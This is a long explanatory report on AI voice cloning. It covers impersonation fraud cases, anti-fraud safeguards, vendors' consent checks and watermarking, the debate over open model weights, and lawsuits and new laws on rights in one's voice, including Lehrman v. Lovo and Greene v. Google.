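Many victims never complain to the FBI. Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated from their survey that scammers took about $68 billion from 15 million American adults in 2025. IC3 received only one complaint, about any crime, for every 15 of those victims. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives an estimate more than twice as high, so the extent of under-reporting is very uncertain. In the Gallup survey, 12 per cent of scams involved AI or a deepfake, much more than the FBI's 2.2 per cent, but the survey also depends on what victims noticed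 or believed.

If the charges in New York are correct, the FBI's count also missed much of the executive fraud. If the $129 million in losses was spread evenly over the 20 months, about $77 million would have been lost in 2025, two and a half times the $30.3 million that IC3 recorded for all AI-related business email compromise that year. Some of the victims were abroad, and others may have gone to the police directly or reported the fraud without mentioning AI.

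Security companies sell protection, so their figures call for particular caution. McAfee's tests, which Arshad cites, produced a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker from three seconds of audio. Like other similarity scores, this doesn't measure what share of relatives the clone would fool.

The evidence is much stronger when investigators can examine how the fake was made. In the New Hampshire robocall case, they had the recording, the emails ordering it and an account from the man who produced it. Hong Kong police also concluded that fraudsters had used deepfakes in a 2024 video call to an employee of the engineering firm Arup. According to Arshad, the employee had suspected phishing but put the doubts aside because the other people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues. All of them were fakes, and the employee paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. Because the fraudsters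 imitated faces as well as voices, it is unclear from this case how much the voices contributed.

The New York case falls between these and the Martinez call. A grand jury has charged the men with using AI to imitate people, which is more than a victim's suspicion but less than proof. Bot Mutiny notes that the official release doesn't name the software or explain how the imitation worked. A trial could provide that evidence, such as recordings of the calls or records from a voice-cloning service.

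### Which step the usual advice interrupts

Huffman advises anyone who receives an unexpected request for money to verify it through a phone number or app they already trust. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati who studies voices and persuasion, says in Arshad's article that people become more trusting when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. She recommends that families agree on a code word. Both measures confirm identity without relying on the voice, but a code word can be checked during the call, while Huffman's method requires separate contact.

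| Safeguard | What it interrupts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | The false identity | The victim has to end the call or get help from somebody else |
| Code word | The false identity, during the call | The victim has to be able to ask for it |
| Looking up the lawyer's number independently | The second impostor's backing for the story | The employee may not think of the lawyer as part of the fraud |
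| Second person to approve a new payee | The payment | The employee may have the power to bypass the rule |
| Compulsory delay | The urgency | Managers may make exceptions |

In Martinez, a call to the daughter immediately ended a deception that had lasted five hours. The call would have worked just as well against a perfect clone, because it established that the daughter was safe and didn't depend on recognizing a fake voice. Making the call was hard while a man was giving orders and threatening her life, but another person could have made it from a second phone. Families also need to know whom else to ring, such as a flatmate or workplace, in case the relative doesn't answer.

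A code word would probably have helped Del Mastro less. The man played her daughter's voice briefly and ordered her not to speak, so she had no chance to ask for the word. A refusal to let her daughter answer would have been suspicious, but a real kidnapper might refuse too. A code word is better suited to a conversation, such as one with a supposed grandchild who asks for money after a car accident. Even then, a real relative may panic and forget the word, so a wrong answer is a reason to call back rather than proof of fraud.

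In the executive fraud, calling the real chief executive on a number from the company's own records could have stopped the scheme before the lawyer became involved. Calling the lawyer would have helped only if the employee had found the law firm's number independently, because the impostor could have answered any number he supplied. Heaton recommends going through the firm's switchboard.

Unlike either call, a second approver can stop the payment even when the first employee is completely convinced. Heaton suggests two named approvers for any first payment to a new account, one of whom didn't take the original request, and a written rule that no deal is too confidential for the normal checks. The rule is safest if the payment system enforces it, since an employee who believes in the secret deal may otherwise make an exception. Heaton also proposes holding large, urgent first payments until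 somebody has called back, with a guarantee that staff won't get into trouble for the delay, even if the request really came from the chief executive.

Neither Heaton nor Huffman gives figures for how often these checks prevent a loss, so the argument for them is based on how the frauds work. Once a victim has sent the money, the remaining step is to call the bank and report the fraud immediately. In the New York case, prosecutors say the money went to accounts in at least nine countries before the group converted it to cryptocurrency.

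## Consent checks, withheld models and watermarks

Relatives and employees can check a voice only after a fraudster has cloned it, but the company that provides the cloning software can act earlier. It can ask for evidence that the voice's owner consents, decline to offer cloning, or mark the generated speech so that software can recognise it later.

### Six products and one employee's voice

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a study of six voice-cloning services. Its testers tried to clone an employee's voice with each service, using existing audio. It found that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

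| Service | Requirement before cloning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Tick a box, or make a similar declaration of the right to clone the voice | The declaration was enough |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice live instead of uploading a file | The testers played the existing audio from a computer |
| Descript | Record a set consent statement | Harder to get past, but not secure |

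Press accounts differ on how easy it is to bypass Descript's consent check. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that Consumer Reports thought it was easy, while NBC Miami says the consent statement is difficult to fake without another company's cloning service. Both can be true, because four such services required only a declaration, so Descript's check depended partly on its competitors' safeguards.

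A company can confirm that a speaker agrees without knowing who its customer is. Thomas Claburn of *The Register* reports that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address to open an account. Descript therefore knew little about its users, although it had the best consent check of the six.

A consent checkbox gives the company a clear reason to close the account of somebody who lied, but it won't stop a person who is already planning a fraud.

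The study measured how easily a stranger could make a clone, not how often customers misuse one. It also focused on the moment of cloning, so it gave less weight to safeguards elsewhere. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* lists some that ElevenLabs already had, including customer screening and a system that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. That system does not protect private people such as the daughter in the Martinez call.

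### Speechify sixteen months later

The most detailed retest since then covers only one of the six companies, Speechify. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes tests of the company's free and paid products. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles prepared the complaint for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission.

By July 2026 Speechify was showing users a script for the voice's owner to read, in addition to the box. This resembles Descript's check, but the Federation found that the software didn't compare the recording with the script, so it accepted a recording of any words. Users could also upload a file instead. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and of a public figure who had no agreement with the company.

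They then tested whether Speechify would refuse suspicious text by entering scripts based on known scams, such as a manager asking for five $100 gift cards and a frightened grandchild asking for $5,000 in bail. The service generated speech for all of them. It also generated the message from the New Hampshire robocall, two and a half years after that call, in a voice cloned from one of Biden's speeches.

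The Federation is an advocacy group arguing for legal action, and its complaint is an accusation rather than a regulator's finding. The tests don't show how many criminals use Speechify. The Federation's objection that false names leave no trail to a real person also seems too strong, because voice cloning is part of a paid plan, advertised at $19 a month and, according to the complaint, billed annually. A $228 payment would often leave a record, and payment records helped investigators in the robocall case.

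Still, the script is arguably worse than the box alone, because a visitor who sees it may assume that Speechify verifies consent. The Federation calls it deceptive for that reason.

### Google's spoken consent

Google introduced a stricter procedure with Gemini 3.8 TTS in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*, and Google's developer guide describe the main steps:

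1. The user supplies a 30-second sample of the voice and a separate recording in which its owner gives consent.
2. The software checks that the voice in the consent recording matches the voice in the sample.
3. If they match, Google creates the cloned voice and gives the user an identifier for it.
4. The user sends the identifier with each new text, and Google returns marked audio.

Google doesn't explain how the software compares the voices, but the task is speaker verification, which usually means comparing two speaker embeddings. Suppose the software required a similarity of 0.70. A customer who used a stranger's interview as the sample and recorded the consent in their own voice might score 0.30 and fail. The voice's real owner might score 0.85 on most days but 0.66 with a heavy cold, and a sister with a similar voice might score 0.72. A higher threshold would keep out the sister but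 reject the owner more often.

A match is evidence that both recordings contain the same person's voice, which neither a ticked box nor Speechify's script provides. It doesn't identify that person or show that they understood what the clone was for or agreed without pressure. The consent recording could also be synthetic, a weakness Consumer Reports found in Descript's check, and the published descriptions don't explain how Google guards against this.

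*Voice Cloning with Consent* describes another design, in which a language model writes two new sentences for the speaker to read in each session. One gives consent and names the speech model, and the other is about a topic such as the weather, to supply a wider range of sounds for cloning. A recording from an earlier session contains the wrong sentences, so it fails if the software checks the words. The consent recording is also the voice sample, so nobody can combine one person's consent with another person's voice. This method, too, needs a way to recognise synthetic speech.

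Consent also has to cover the whole time a cloned voice is kept. Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, gives a limit of 200 stored voices per project. Google deletes a voice after a year without use, but each use restarts the year, so a voice in regular use can be kept indefinitely on the basis of one recording. A developer can instead choose a temporary key that expires after seven days. The temporary key would be safer for an actor who agreed to a single advertisement, but the developer decides whether to use it.

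Google's rule about whose voice a customer may copy is broader than its consent check. The announcement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground*, allows "your voice or a voice you have the rights to use". A studio might hold those rights under an old contract with an actor, but under the new procedure it would still need the actor to record their consent.

### Where Google offers cloning

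The developer guide lists voice replication for both Gemini 3.8 models and doesn't mention any country or region where it is unavailable. Google's terms or the product itself may still restrict where customers can use it.

Google's older cloning product, Chirp 3 instant custom voice, gained support in October 2025 for creating voice-cloning keys in the "eu" and "us" regions, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud TTS release notes*. A cloud region is where Google's computers process the request. Different rules may apply in the customer's own country, so the regions listed in the notes don't determine who may clone a voice.

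### Voice Engine and VALL-E 2

OpenAI and Microsoft both decided in 2024 that a consent check wasn't enough for a general release. In March, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech, and gave access only to a small group of partners. The partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners the voice was synthetic, and they couldn't let their own users create voices. OpenAI also called for banks to stop using voices to identify customers.

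OpenAI withheld only Voice Engine's ability to clone voices. The model already produced the preset voices available to any developer or ChatGPT user. One partner, a hospital group in Rhode Island, used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech, using a video she had recorded for a school project. A restricted model can therefore still help patients, but only at hospitals the company has chosen.

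By December 2025 OpenAI was selling Custom Voices for customer-service agents and brand characters. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announces broader access, but only for "eligible customers", who have to go through an account director or the sales team. According to its documentation, OpenAI also asks for a recorded consent phrase along with the voice sample. The company had moved from choosing a few partners to screening business customers.

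Microsoft had no plans in 2024 to put VALL-E 2 into a product or give the public access to it. Its researchers cited the risk that people would use it to impersonate others or fool voice-identification systems. They wrote that a version for real speakers should include a way to confirm that the speaker approves and a detector for synthetic speech.

Microsoft's restraint with VALL-E 2 did not extend to all its voice cloning. In the same year, its cloud business made a feature called personal voice generally available to approved customers, who could clone a speaker from a short sample after submitting a recorded consent statement. In August 2025, Microsoft's researchers released VibeVoice for anyone to download. They removed its speech-generation code within weeks, after others had already copied it, and said that people had used VibeVoice in ways that conflicted with its stated purpose.

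Withholding a model delays other people's access only until somebody releases a comparable one. F5-TTS was available to download by October 2024, about half a year after the Voice Engine preview, and Qwen3-TTS and IndexTTS2 followed. The delay may still have been useful, because OpenAI announced Voice Engine two months after the New Hampshire robocall, in a presidential election year, when few banks or voters had experience with cloned voices. Nobody has measured how many frauds the delay prevented.

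### Hiding a signal in speech

A watermark is a faint signal added to speech after the software has generated it. People can't hear the signal, but a matching detector can find it.

Let x be the original audio and w a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, with one entry for each audio value. The software adds the pattern at a low strength, a:

y = x + a × w

To look for the mark, the detector multiplies each value of the audio by the corresponding entry of the pattern and averages the results:

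average(y × w) = average(x × w) + a

The last term is exactly a because w × w is always 1. Speech has no relation to the secret pattern, so the products x × w are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel out. Their average has a typical size of σ/√N, where σ is the typical size of the audio values and N is the number of values.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and a is 0.001, so the mark is a hundred times weaker than the speech. One second of audio has 24,000 values, and the leftover is typically 0.1/√24,000, or about 0.00065. The mark is only about 1.5 times as large, which is not enough to be sure it is there. Over ten seconds the leftover shrinks to about 0.0002, and the mark is nearly five times as large. Chance would produce such a result in fewer than one in a million unmarked clips.

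Practical systems replace the fixed pattern with one that a neural network fits to each recording. AudioSeal, which Meta's researchers published in 2024, trains two networks together, a generator and a detector. The generator produces a quiet signal to add to the speech. The detector then estimates the probability that the watermark is present at each audio sample, of which there are 16,000 per second.

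Between the two networks, the training software alters the audio in common ways, including compression, so that the generator learns patterns that survive. It also leaves some stretches unmarked, so that the detector learns where a mark begins and ends. The training balances two goals:

L = λ₁ × (detection error) + λ₂ × (audible difference)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the compromise. If λ₂ is too small, the mark is easy to find but spoils the sound.

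AudioSeal marks each moment of audio separately, which helps with detecting partial fakes. If someone uses a system like Voicebox to replace a 0.4-second word in a ten-second recording, only 4 per cent of the clip is synthetic. A detector that averaged over the whole clip could miss the change, but AudioSeal's can locate the word. AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 values, which a company could use to identify the model version.

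Google's SynthID adds a watermark to a spectrogram of the audio and converts the result back into a waveform. Constantin reports that every clip from Google's Gemini audio models carries this watermark, whether or not the voice is a clone. According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, the company had already used SynthID for its previous generation of speech models.

### How often detectors find the mark

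AudioSeal's developers tested whether its detector could still separate marked from unmarked clips after ordinary processing. Its accuracy was close to 100 per cent after MP3 or AAC compression, about 99 per cent after the audio was sped up by a quarter, and about 98 per cent after compression with the neural codec EnCodec. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy to expect in use, because the developers chose the best threshold for each kind of processing after seeing the results, and half of the test clips carried the mark. Google has described SynthID as robust to added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed, but that description does not include a detection rate.

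Marks can nevertheless be lost or removed, so a clip without one may still be synthetic.

A watermark that survives is much stronger evidence than an alarm from a detector that works without watermarks, because ordinary speech shouldn't contain the pattern. In the earlier example of 100,000 calls, 100 of them clones, fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms were right. Suppose instead that half of the clones carry a watermark, and that the detector finds 95 per cent of those marks and raises a false alarm on one real call in 10,000. It would correctly flag about 48 clones and wrongly flag about 10 real callers, so roughly 83 per cent of its alarms would be right. But it would miss about 52 clones, 50 of which had no watermark. These rates are assumptions, and a phone line could lower the share of marks found.

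Google also attaches content credentials to speech in cloned voices, following C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. The software computes a hash, a short number derived from the file's contents, and uses a secret key to sign both the hash and a note of how the audio originated. Anyone can check the signature with a public key and recompute the hash, which will no longer match if somebody has changed the audio.

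Credentials can hold more detail than a 16-bit watermark, and they reveal tampering. But they are attached to the file rather than the sound, so they are more useful to a newspaper that receives a recording by email than to a mother who answers the phone. A valid signature proves only who signed the credentials, and the recipient has to decide whether to trust the signer.

### The dispute over open weights

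All these measures depend on a company controlling access to the model. When developers publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone with a suitable computer can run it. No provider then checks consent, screens the text, closes accounts or ensures that the output carries a mark.

VibeVoice is the best evidence for opponents of open release. Microsoft had built in an audible disclaimer and a watermark, yet within weeks of releasing the model it concluded that people were misusing it, and it couldn't retrieve the copies they had downloaded. With an online service, by contrast, a company can fix a flaw for every user the same day it finds it.

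The evidence that open models have increased fraud is much weaker. The robocall is the only case described earlier in which the software is known, and it was made with a commercial service, ElevenLabs. A criminal also gains little from installing an open model while a commercial service accepts a ticked box as proof of consent. If commercial services adopted checks like Google's, open models would become the easier option, and the case against releasing them would be stronger.

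Defenders of open weights can argue that downloadable models help research on fake speech. The AT-ADD challenge, for example, tested detectors on speech from several of them. Without open models, researchers depend on what companies allow, and a company can change or withdraw its model before anyone can repeat an experiment. AudioSeal is also open, so outsiders can test how robust its watermarks are.

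Running a speech model on a person's own computer helps protect privacy, because neither the recording of the voice nor the text to be spoken has to leave the computer. This matters to people who use synthetic speech to talk to a doctor or a spouse.

Open release also helps speakers of small languages, who can adapt a model themselves if commercial products don't cover their language. Google's guide lists more than 130 languages for Flash TTS, including Kabyle and Kikuyu. That is wide coverage for a commercial product, but about 2 per cent of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. In 2023, Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project released downloadable speech models for more than 1,100 languages. Those models have fixed voices, so they are evidence for open release of speech synthesis in general but don't show that small languages need models that can clone any voice.

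The argument from disability is harder to answer without cloning, because the user wants one particular voice. Somebody who has already lost their speech can't record the spoken consent that Google requires, although Jia and colleagues hoped to use short samples to help these people. Someone who banked a voice years earlier also risks losing it if they rely on a company. Google deletes a cloned voice after a year without use, and a provider can close or be sold, as PlayHT was when Meta bought the company behind it in 2025. A copy of the model and the voice on the person's own device avoids both problems.

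A service could partly meet this need by having staff review requests from patients who can't speak, using medical and family records instead of a spoken statement. This would take longer than an automatic check and wouldn't protect the patient if the service closed.

Some developers release only part of a system. In 2025 the French laboratory Kyutai published a speech model and a collection of ready-made voices but withheld the component that turns a new recording into a voice. Researchers could study the model and run it privately, and users could choose from the ready-made voices, but a patient who wanted the model to speak in her own voice had to ask Kyutai.

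## Who owns a voice: Lehrman v. Lovo and the new voice laws

Lovo was one of the four companies that required only a declaration before cloning an employee's voice for Consumer Reports. By then, two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, had already sued it. Their suit, filed in May 2024, accused Lovo of selling clones of their voices made from recordings they had supplied for other purposes.

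In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, Lovo asked the court to dismiss the whole case. Judge Oetken (2025) dismissed some claims and let others continue. At this stage a judge assumes that the claimants' account is true and decides whether it would entitle them to a legal remedy, so most of the facts below are still allegations.

### Two small jobs on Fiverr

In October 2019 a customer on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, paid Sage $400 for voice recordings. The customer told her that they were test scripts for radio advertisements and that nobody outside the company would hear them. In May 2020 another customer hired Lehrman for $1,200 and promised to use his recordings only for academic research. Lehrman asked for and received further assurances before he delivered anything. According to the actors, Sage's customer was a co-founder of Lovo and Lehrman's was an employee.

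In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. The voice came from Lovo, which was selling Lehrman's voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo confirmed that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings. It said it had permission, sales were negligible and it had removed the voices. The actors dispute this.

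| Claim | Result in July 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | The Fiverr messages set limits on how Lovo could use the recordings |
| New York law on commercial use of a person's voice | Continues | "Voice" can include a digital copy |
| New York consumer law | Continues | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it may not have had |
| Copyright: playing Sage's own recording to investors | Continues | Lovo copied the recording itself |
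| Copyright: training the software | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | They didn't explain how training worked |
| Copyright: speech made with the clones | Dismissed | Imitating a recording isn't copying it |
| Federal trademark law: false association | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product, not a brand |
| Federal false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo openly sold the voices as clones |
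| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no suitable loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | New York's law on commercial use of a voice replaces such claims |

### A recording and the voice in it

American copyright in a sound recording covers the actual sounds fixed in it. Anyone may make a new recording that imitates those sounds, however closely. When Lovo played part of Sage's recording in a presentation, it reproduced her sounds, so she could sue for copyright infringement. Her copyright doesn't cover the new sounds the software produces when "Sally Coleman" reads a sentence that Sage never recorded, even if listeners can't tell the two voices apart.

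Training falls between these two cases. Software usually has to copy recordings to learn from them, but the actors had said only that Lovo used their voices "to train" its model. Oetken let them add an explanation. Lovo could then argue that training is fair use, an exception to copyright that another federal judge had applied to Anthropic's training on books a few weeks earlier.

Trademark law didn't protect the actors' voices either. It protects signs that tell buyers who made a product, and Oetken found that the actors' customers were paying for the voice itself. He compared the case with an earlier one about a calendar with photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth. Ruth was recognisable, but the photographs were part of the product and didn't indicate who had published it.

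The actors therefore depend mainly on state law. New York forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, a form of what other states call the right of publicity. Lovo argued that the law didn't cover clones, because the state had passed a separate provision on digital replicas that mentions only the dead. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already accepted that a computer-generated image could count as a person's portrait, and he saw no reason to treat voices differently. The clones' invented names didn't change his conclusion.

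The claim still has a one-year time limit. Lovo had published some of the material well before May 2023, a year before the actors sued. With a photograph, the year normally runs from first publication. A clone keeps producing new speech, however, and Oetken thought each new use might restart the one-year period, but he left the question for later.

The consumer claim also matters to Lovo's customers. Lovo told subscribers they could use the voices commercially, but Oetken concluded that subscribers could be liable under New York law. A company that puts a cloned voice in an advertisement can't safely rely on the provider's promise that it has the rights.

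The actors have a simpler argument under contract law, because they have the messages. Contract law wouldn't help someone whose voice a stranger had copied from a podcast, because the two would have no agreement.

Oetken gave the actors 14 days to say whether they would rewrite the training claim. The case doesn't appear to have reached a final judgment by early December 2026, so the actors have yet to prove their allegations.

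### Bette Midler and the hired imitator

Courts dealt with copied voices long before software could clone them. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. She refused, so the agency licensed the song and hired one of her former backing singers to sound as much like her as possible.

A federal appeals court ruled in Midler's favour in 1988. Copyright law didn't block her claim, because it doesn't cover voices, which the court called "more personal than any work of authorship". California's publicity statute didn't help her, because the commercial used someone else's voice. But the court held that the state's judge-made law forbids deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

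That rule covers imitation even when no recording is copied, but only if the voice is well known and the imitation is deliberate. Lehrman and Sage could rely on a New York statute that protects any living person, famous or not.

### David Greene and the podcast host

Lovo admitted where its voices came from, but Google gives a different account of the voice that David Greene, a former host of National Public Radio's *Morning Edition*, believes is a copy of his own.

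Google's NotebookLM turns documents into a podcast with two synthetic hosts. David Greene sued Google in January 2026, alleging that the male host has his sound, cadence and mannerisms. Google says it based the voice on a professional actor it paid, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google responds to claim that it stole David Greene's voice* (2026).

Greene's complaint, *Greene v. Google* (Boies Schiller Flexner, 2026), contains no direct evidence that Google used his recordings. It cites journalists and users who thought the AI host's voice was his, including a reviewer who wrote that it sounded "eerily like" him. It also cites a voice-recognition company that compared the AI host with Greene's broadcasts. On a scale from −100 to 100, the company reported a confidence of 53 to 60 per cent that Google had trained on his voice, and it treats anything above 50 as relatively high. It found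 little or no similarity between the AI host and other hosts at the network, which counts against the idea that the AI host merely has a typical public-radio voice.

As with the similarity scores described earlier, the software compares how two voices sound and can't detect why they sound alike, so a score of 53 on that scale doesn't mean there is a 53 per cent chance that Google copied Greene. Suppose only one man in 10,000 would match the AI host as closely as Greene does. Among 100 million men, about 10,000 would still match that closely, and Google's actor could be one of them. Greene's many clear recordings make him a more likely source than a random man. But he was tested because listeners had already noticed a resemblance, so a high score is less surprising than it would be for a randomly chosen broadcaster.

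The complaint argues that Greene's voice couldn't appear in the podcasts unless it had been in the training data, but a different person with a similar voice could have supplied the data. Comparing the AI host's voice with the actor's recordings would be a better test, and a court could order Google to produce those recordings and its instructions to the actor. If the host matched the actor much better than it matched Greene, copying would look unlikely. Greene could still have a claim like Midler's if Google had chosen or coached the actor to sound like him.

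So the court may have to decide whether the public hears Greene in the voice and whether Google intended that. In the Lovo case, the parties agree on the source of the clones, so the main question is what Lovo was allowed to do with the recordings.

Google first argued that Greene was really complaining about copied broadcasts, so federal copyright law displaced his state claims. In July 2026, Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Greene v. Google LLC* and sent the case back to a California state court. He reasoned that Greene's claims concern what NotebookLM produces, regardless of what went into it, and that Midler's case applies to software as well as to human imitators. Breyer let the publicity claims proceed based on the same distinction that Oetken had used to dismiss a copyright claim.

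In October a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that a claim should fail even if the facts alleged are true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). The case can continue, but nobody has yet decided whether the voice is Greene's.

Musicians suing Suno, an AI music company, may find it easier to show a link to a particular person. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes their proposed class action, which a judge has let continue, according to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026). That article reports the musicians' claim that users can type in an artist's name and get songs that evoke the artist. A typed name shows whom the user wanted, but the musicians may still have to show that the result uses their identity and not just their style.

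### What the newer laws add

Legislators have responded with laws that give people control over copies of their voice, restrict the collection of voice data or, in the European Union, require labels on synthetic speech.

| Law and status | Whom it protects | What it forbids or requires | Who is liable | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024 | Everyone, including for a time after death | Unauthorised use of a real or simulated voice | Users, publishers and makers of tools meant mainly for unauthorised copying | News, comment, satire and parody, as far as the US Constitution protects them |
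| US NO FAKES Act, a bill that passed a Senate committee on 18 June 2026 | Everyone, and heirs for up to 70 years | Unauthorised digital replicas | Those who make or distribute them, and platforms that don't remove them after notice | News and parody |
| Denmark's draft law of 2025, with a planned start of 31 March 2026 | Everyone, until 50 years after death | Publishing realistic digital imitations without consent | Whoever publishes them | Satire, parody and social criticism, with limits |
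| EU AI Act, Article 50, from 2 August 2026 | Mainly listeners | Machine-readable marks on synthetic audio and disclosure of deepfakes | Providers for the marks, professional users for the disclosure | Lighter disclosure for art and satire |
| Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, in force since 2008 | People whose voiceprints a company collects | Written notice and consent before collection | Private companies | Government bodies, their contractors and many financial firms |
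| China's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021 | Everyone with an identifiable voice | Using the voice without consent | Companies that make or use it, with damages depending on fault | Reasonable use for news, teaching and the public interest |

The Danish row gives the government's draft and planned date, which don't show whether parliament passed the law or kept its wording. For the EU's labelling duty, legislators agreed in 2026 to give systems already on the market a few months beyond the start date to add machine-readable marks.

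Tennessee's law goes furthest in covering the companies that make cloning software. It defines a voice as sound that listeners can identify as a particular person's, whether recorded or simulated. Under that definition, Lehrman and Sage would not have had to argue about whether the law covers clones, as they did with New York's older statute.

The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right throughout the United States. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, describes this as a new federal intellectual property right for every individual. The bill was introduced in the Senate on 20 May 2026, according to RBR's *Judiciary Committee OKs 'NO FAKES Act'*. There is also a House version, according to the Office of Congresswoman María Elvira Salazar's *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances* (2026). Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill by early December. If Congress doesn't enact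 it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The EU's rule wouldn't have stopped Lovo from selling "Kyle Snow", because a provider can comply by marking the audio, whether or not the speaker agreed to the clone. Like the American ruling on automated calls, the rule mainly concerns the listener. It also applies to openly released models.

Illinois regulates an earlier step, the collection of a voiceprint. Claimants can seek $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving that anyone made a clone. Whether cloning involves a voiceprint may depend on how the software works. A speaker embedding from a verification encoder looks like a voiceprint, but VALL-E computes no such embedding, so it would be harder to argue that cloning with VALL-E involves one.

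Several lawsuits concern the recordings companies collect for training. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) reports allegations that the companies collected users' recordings without consent. Google and Meta have asked judges to dismiss similar suits by book narrators and others, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

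The closest foreign parallel to Lehrman and Sage's case comes from China. A voice actor recorded audiobooks for a company that owned the copyright in the recordings. The company gave the recordings to a software firm, which used them to make and sell a synthetic voice. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court held that owning the recordings didn't give the company the right to let others clone her voice. It ordered the two firms to pay her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. It didn't order damages from a business that had bought the synthetic voice without knowing it was unauthorized, whereas under Oetken's reading of New York law such customers could be liable.

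### Objections to a right in one's voice

Critics worry that voice rights will suppress parody. A comedian who uses a clone of a politician's voice in a sketch could rely on an exemption in Tennessee, and the NO FAKES Act would provide one too. But a platform that receives a complaint has to decide quickly whether the sketch qualifies. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* mentions penalties of up to $750,000 and quotes Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, who sees a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful material. The American Civil Liberties Union also opposes the bill.

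The bill would let the comedian contest the removal by filing a counter-notice, according to Particle.news' *Senate Judiciary Panel Clears No Fakes Act*. But a sketch about an election has little value if it is restored after people have voted. The committee approved the bill unanimously, but three Republican senators still raised free-speech objections, as Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports.

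News organisations need to play fakes to report on them. A broadcaster covering the New Hampshire robocall might play part of it without asking Biden. The NO FAKES Act has an exemption for news, and the National Association of Broadcasters supports the bill. Oetken notes that New York's statute doesn't cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest. Lovo didn't raise that defence, and it would have been hard to apply to an ordinary product.

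Voice protections could also expose performers who naturally sound like somebody famous to lawsuits. Oetken rejected Lehrman and Sage's trademark theory partly because it would have let them sue a new voice actor who happened to sound like them, since trademark infringement doesn't require intent. Midler's rule gives such performers more protection because it covers only deliberate imitation, and the NO FAKES Act is aimed at digital replicas, not human voices. But Tennessee's definition includes simulated voices, which could cover a human impressionist's imitation. The impressionist would then have to rely on the law's knowledge requirement or its exemptions.

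A person who owns the rights to their voice can lose control of it by selling those rights. Oetken cites a case in which a society founded by the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau used rights he had assigned to it to stop his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business. A young actor could likewise sign away their voice for life for one job. According to Ground News, the NO FAKES Act would cap licences for digital replicas at ten years.

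Toolmakers object that they can't know what every customer will do. A speech model that restores a patient's voice can also copy a stranger's, and a developer facing claims for each misuse might withdraw the model. Tennessee's law limits this risk by holding toolmakers liable only if unauthorised copying is the tool's primary purpose or function. A general cloning service could probably argue that most of its uses are authorised, but a website that offered clones of named singers without their consent would have a much weaker case. The limit protects useful software, but it could also protect a company that only asks users to tick a box confirming they have permission.
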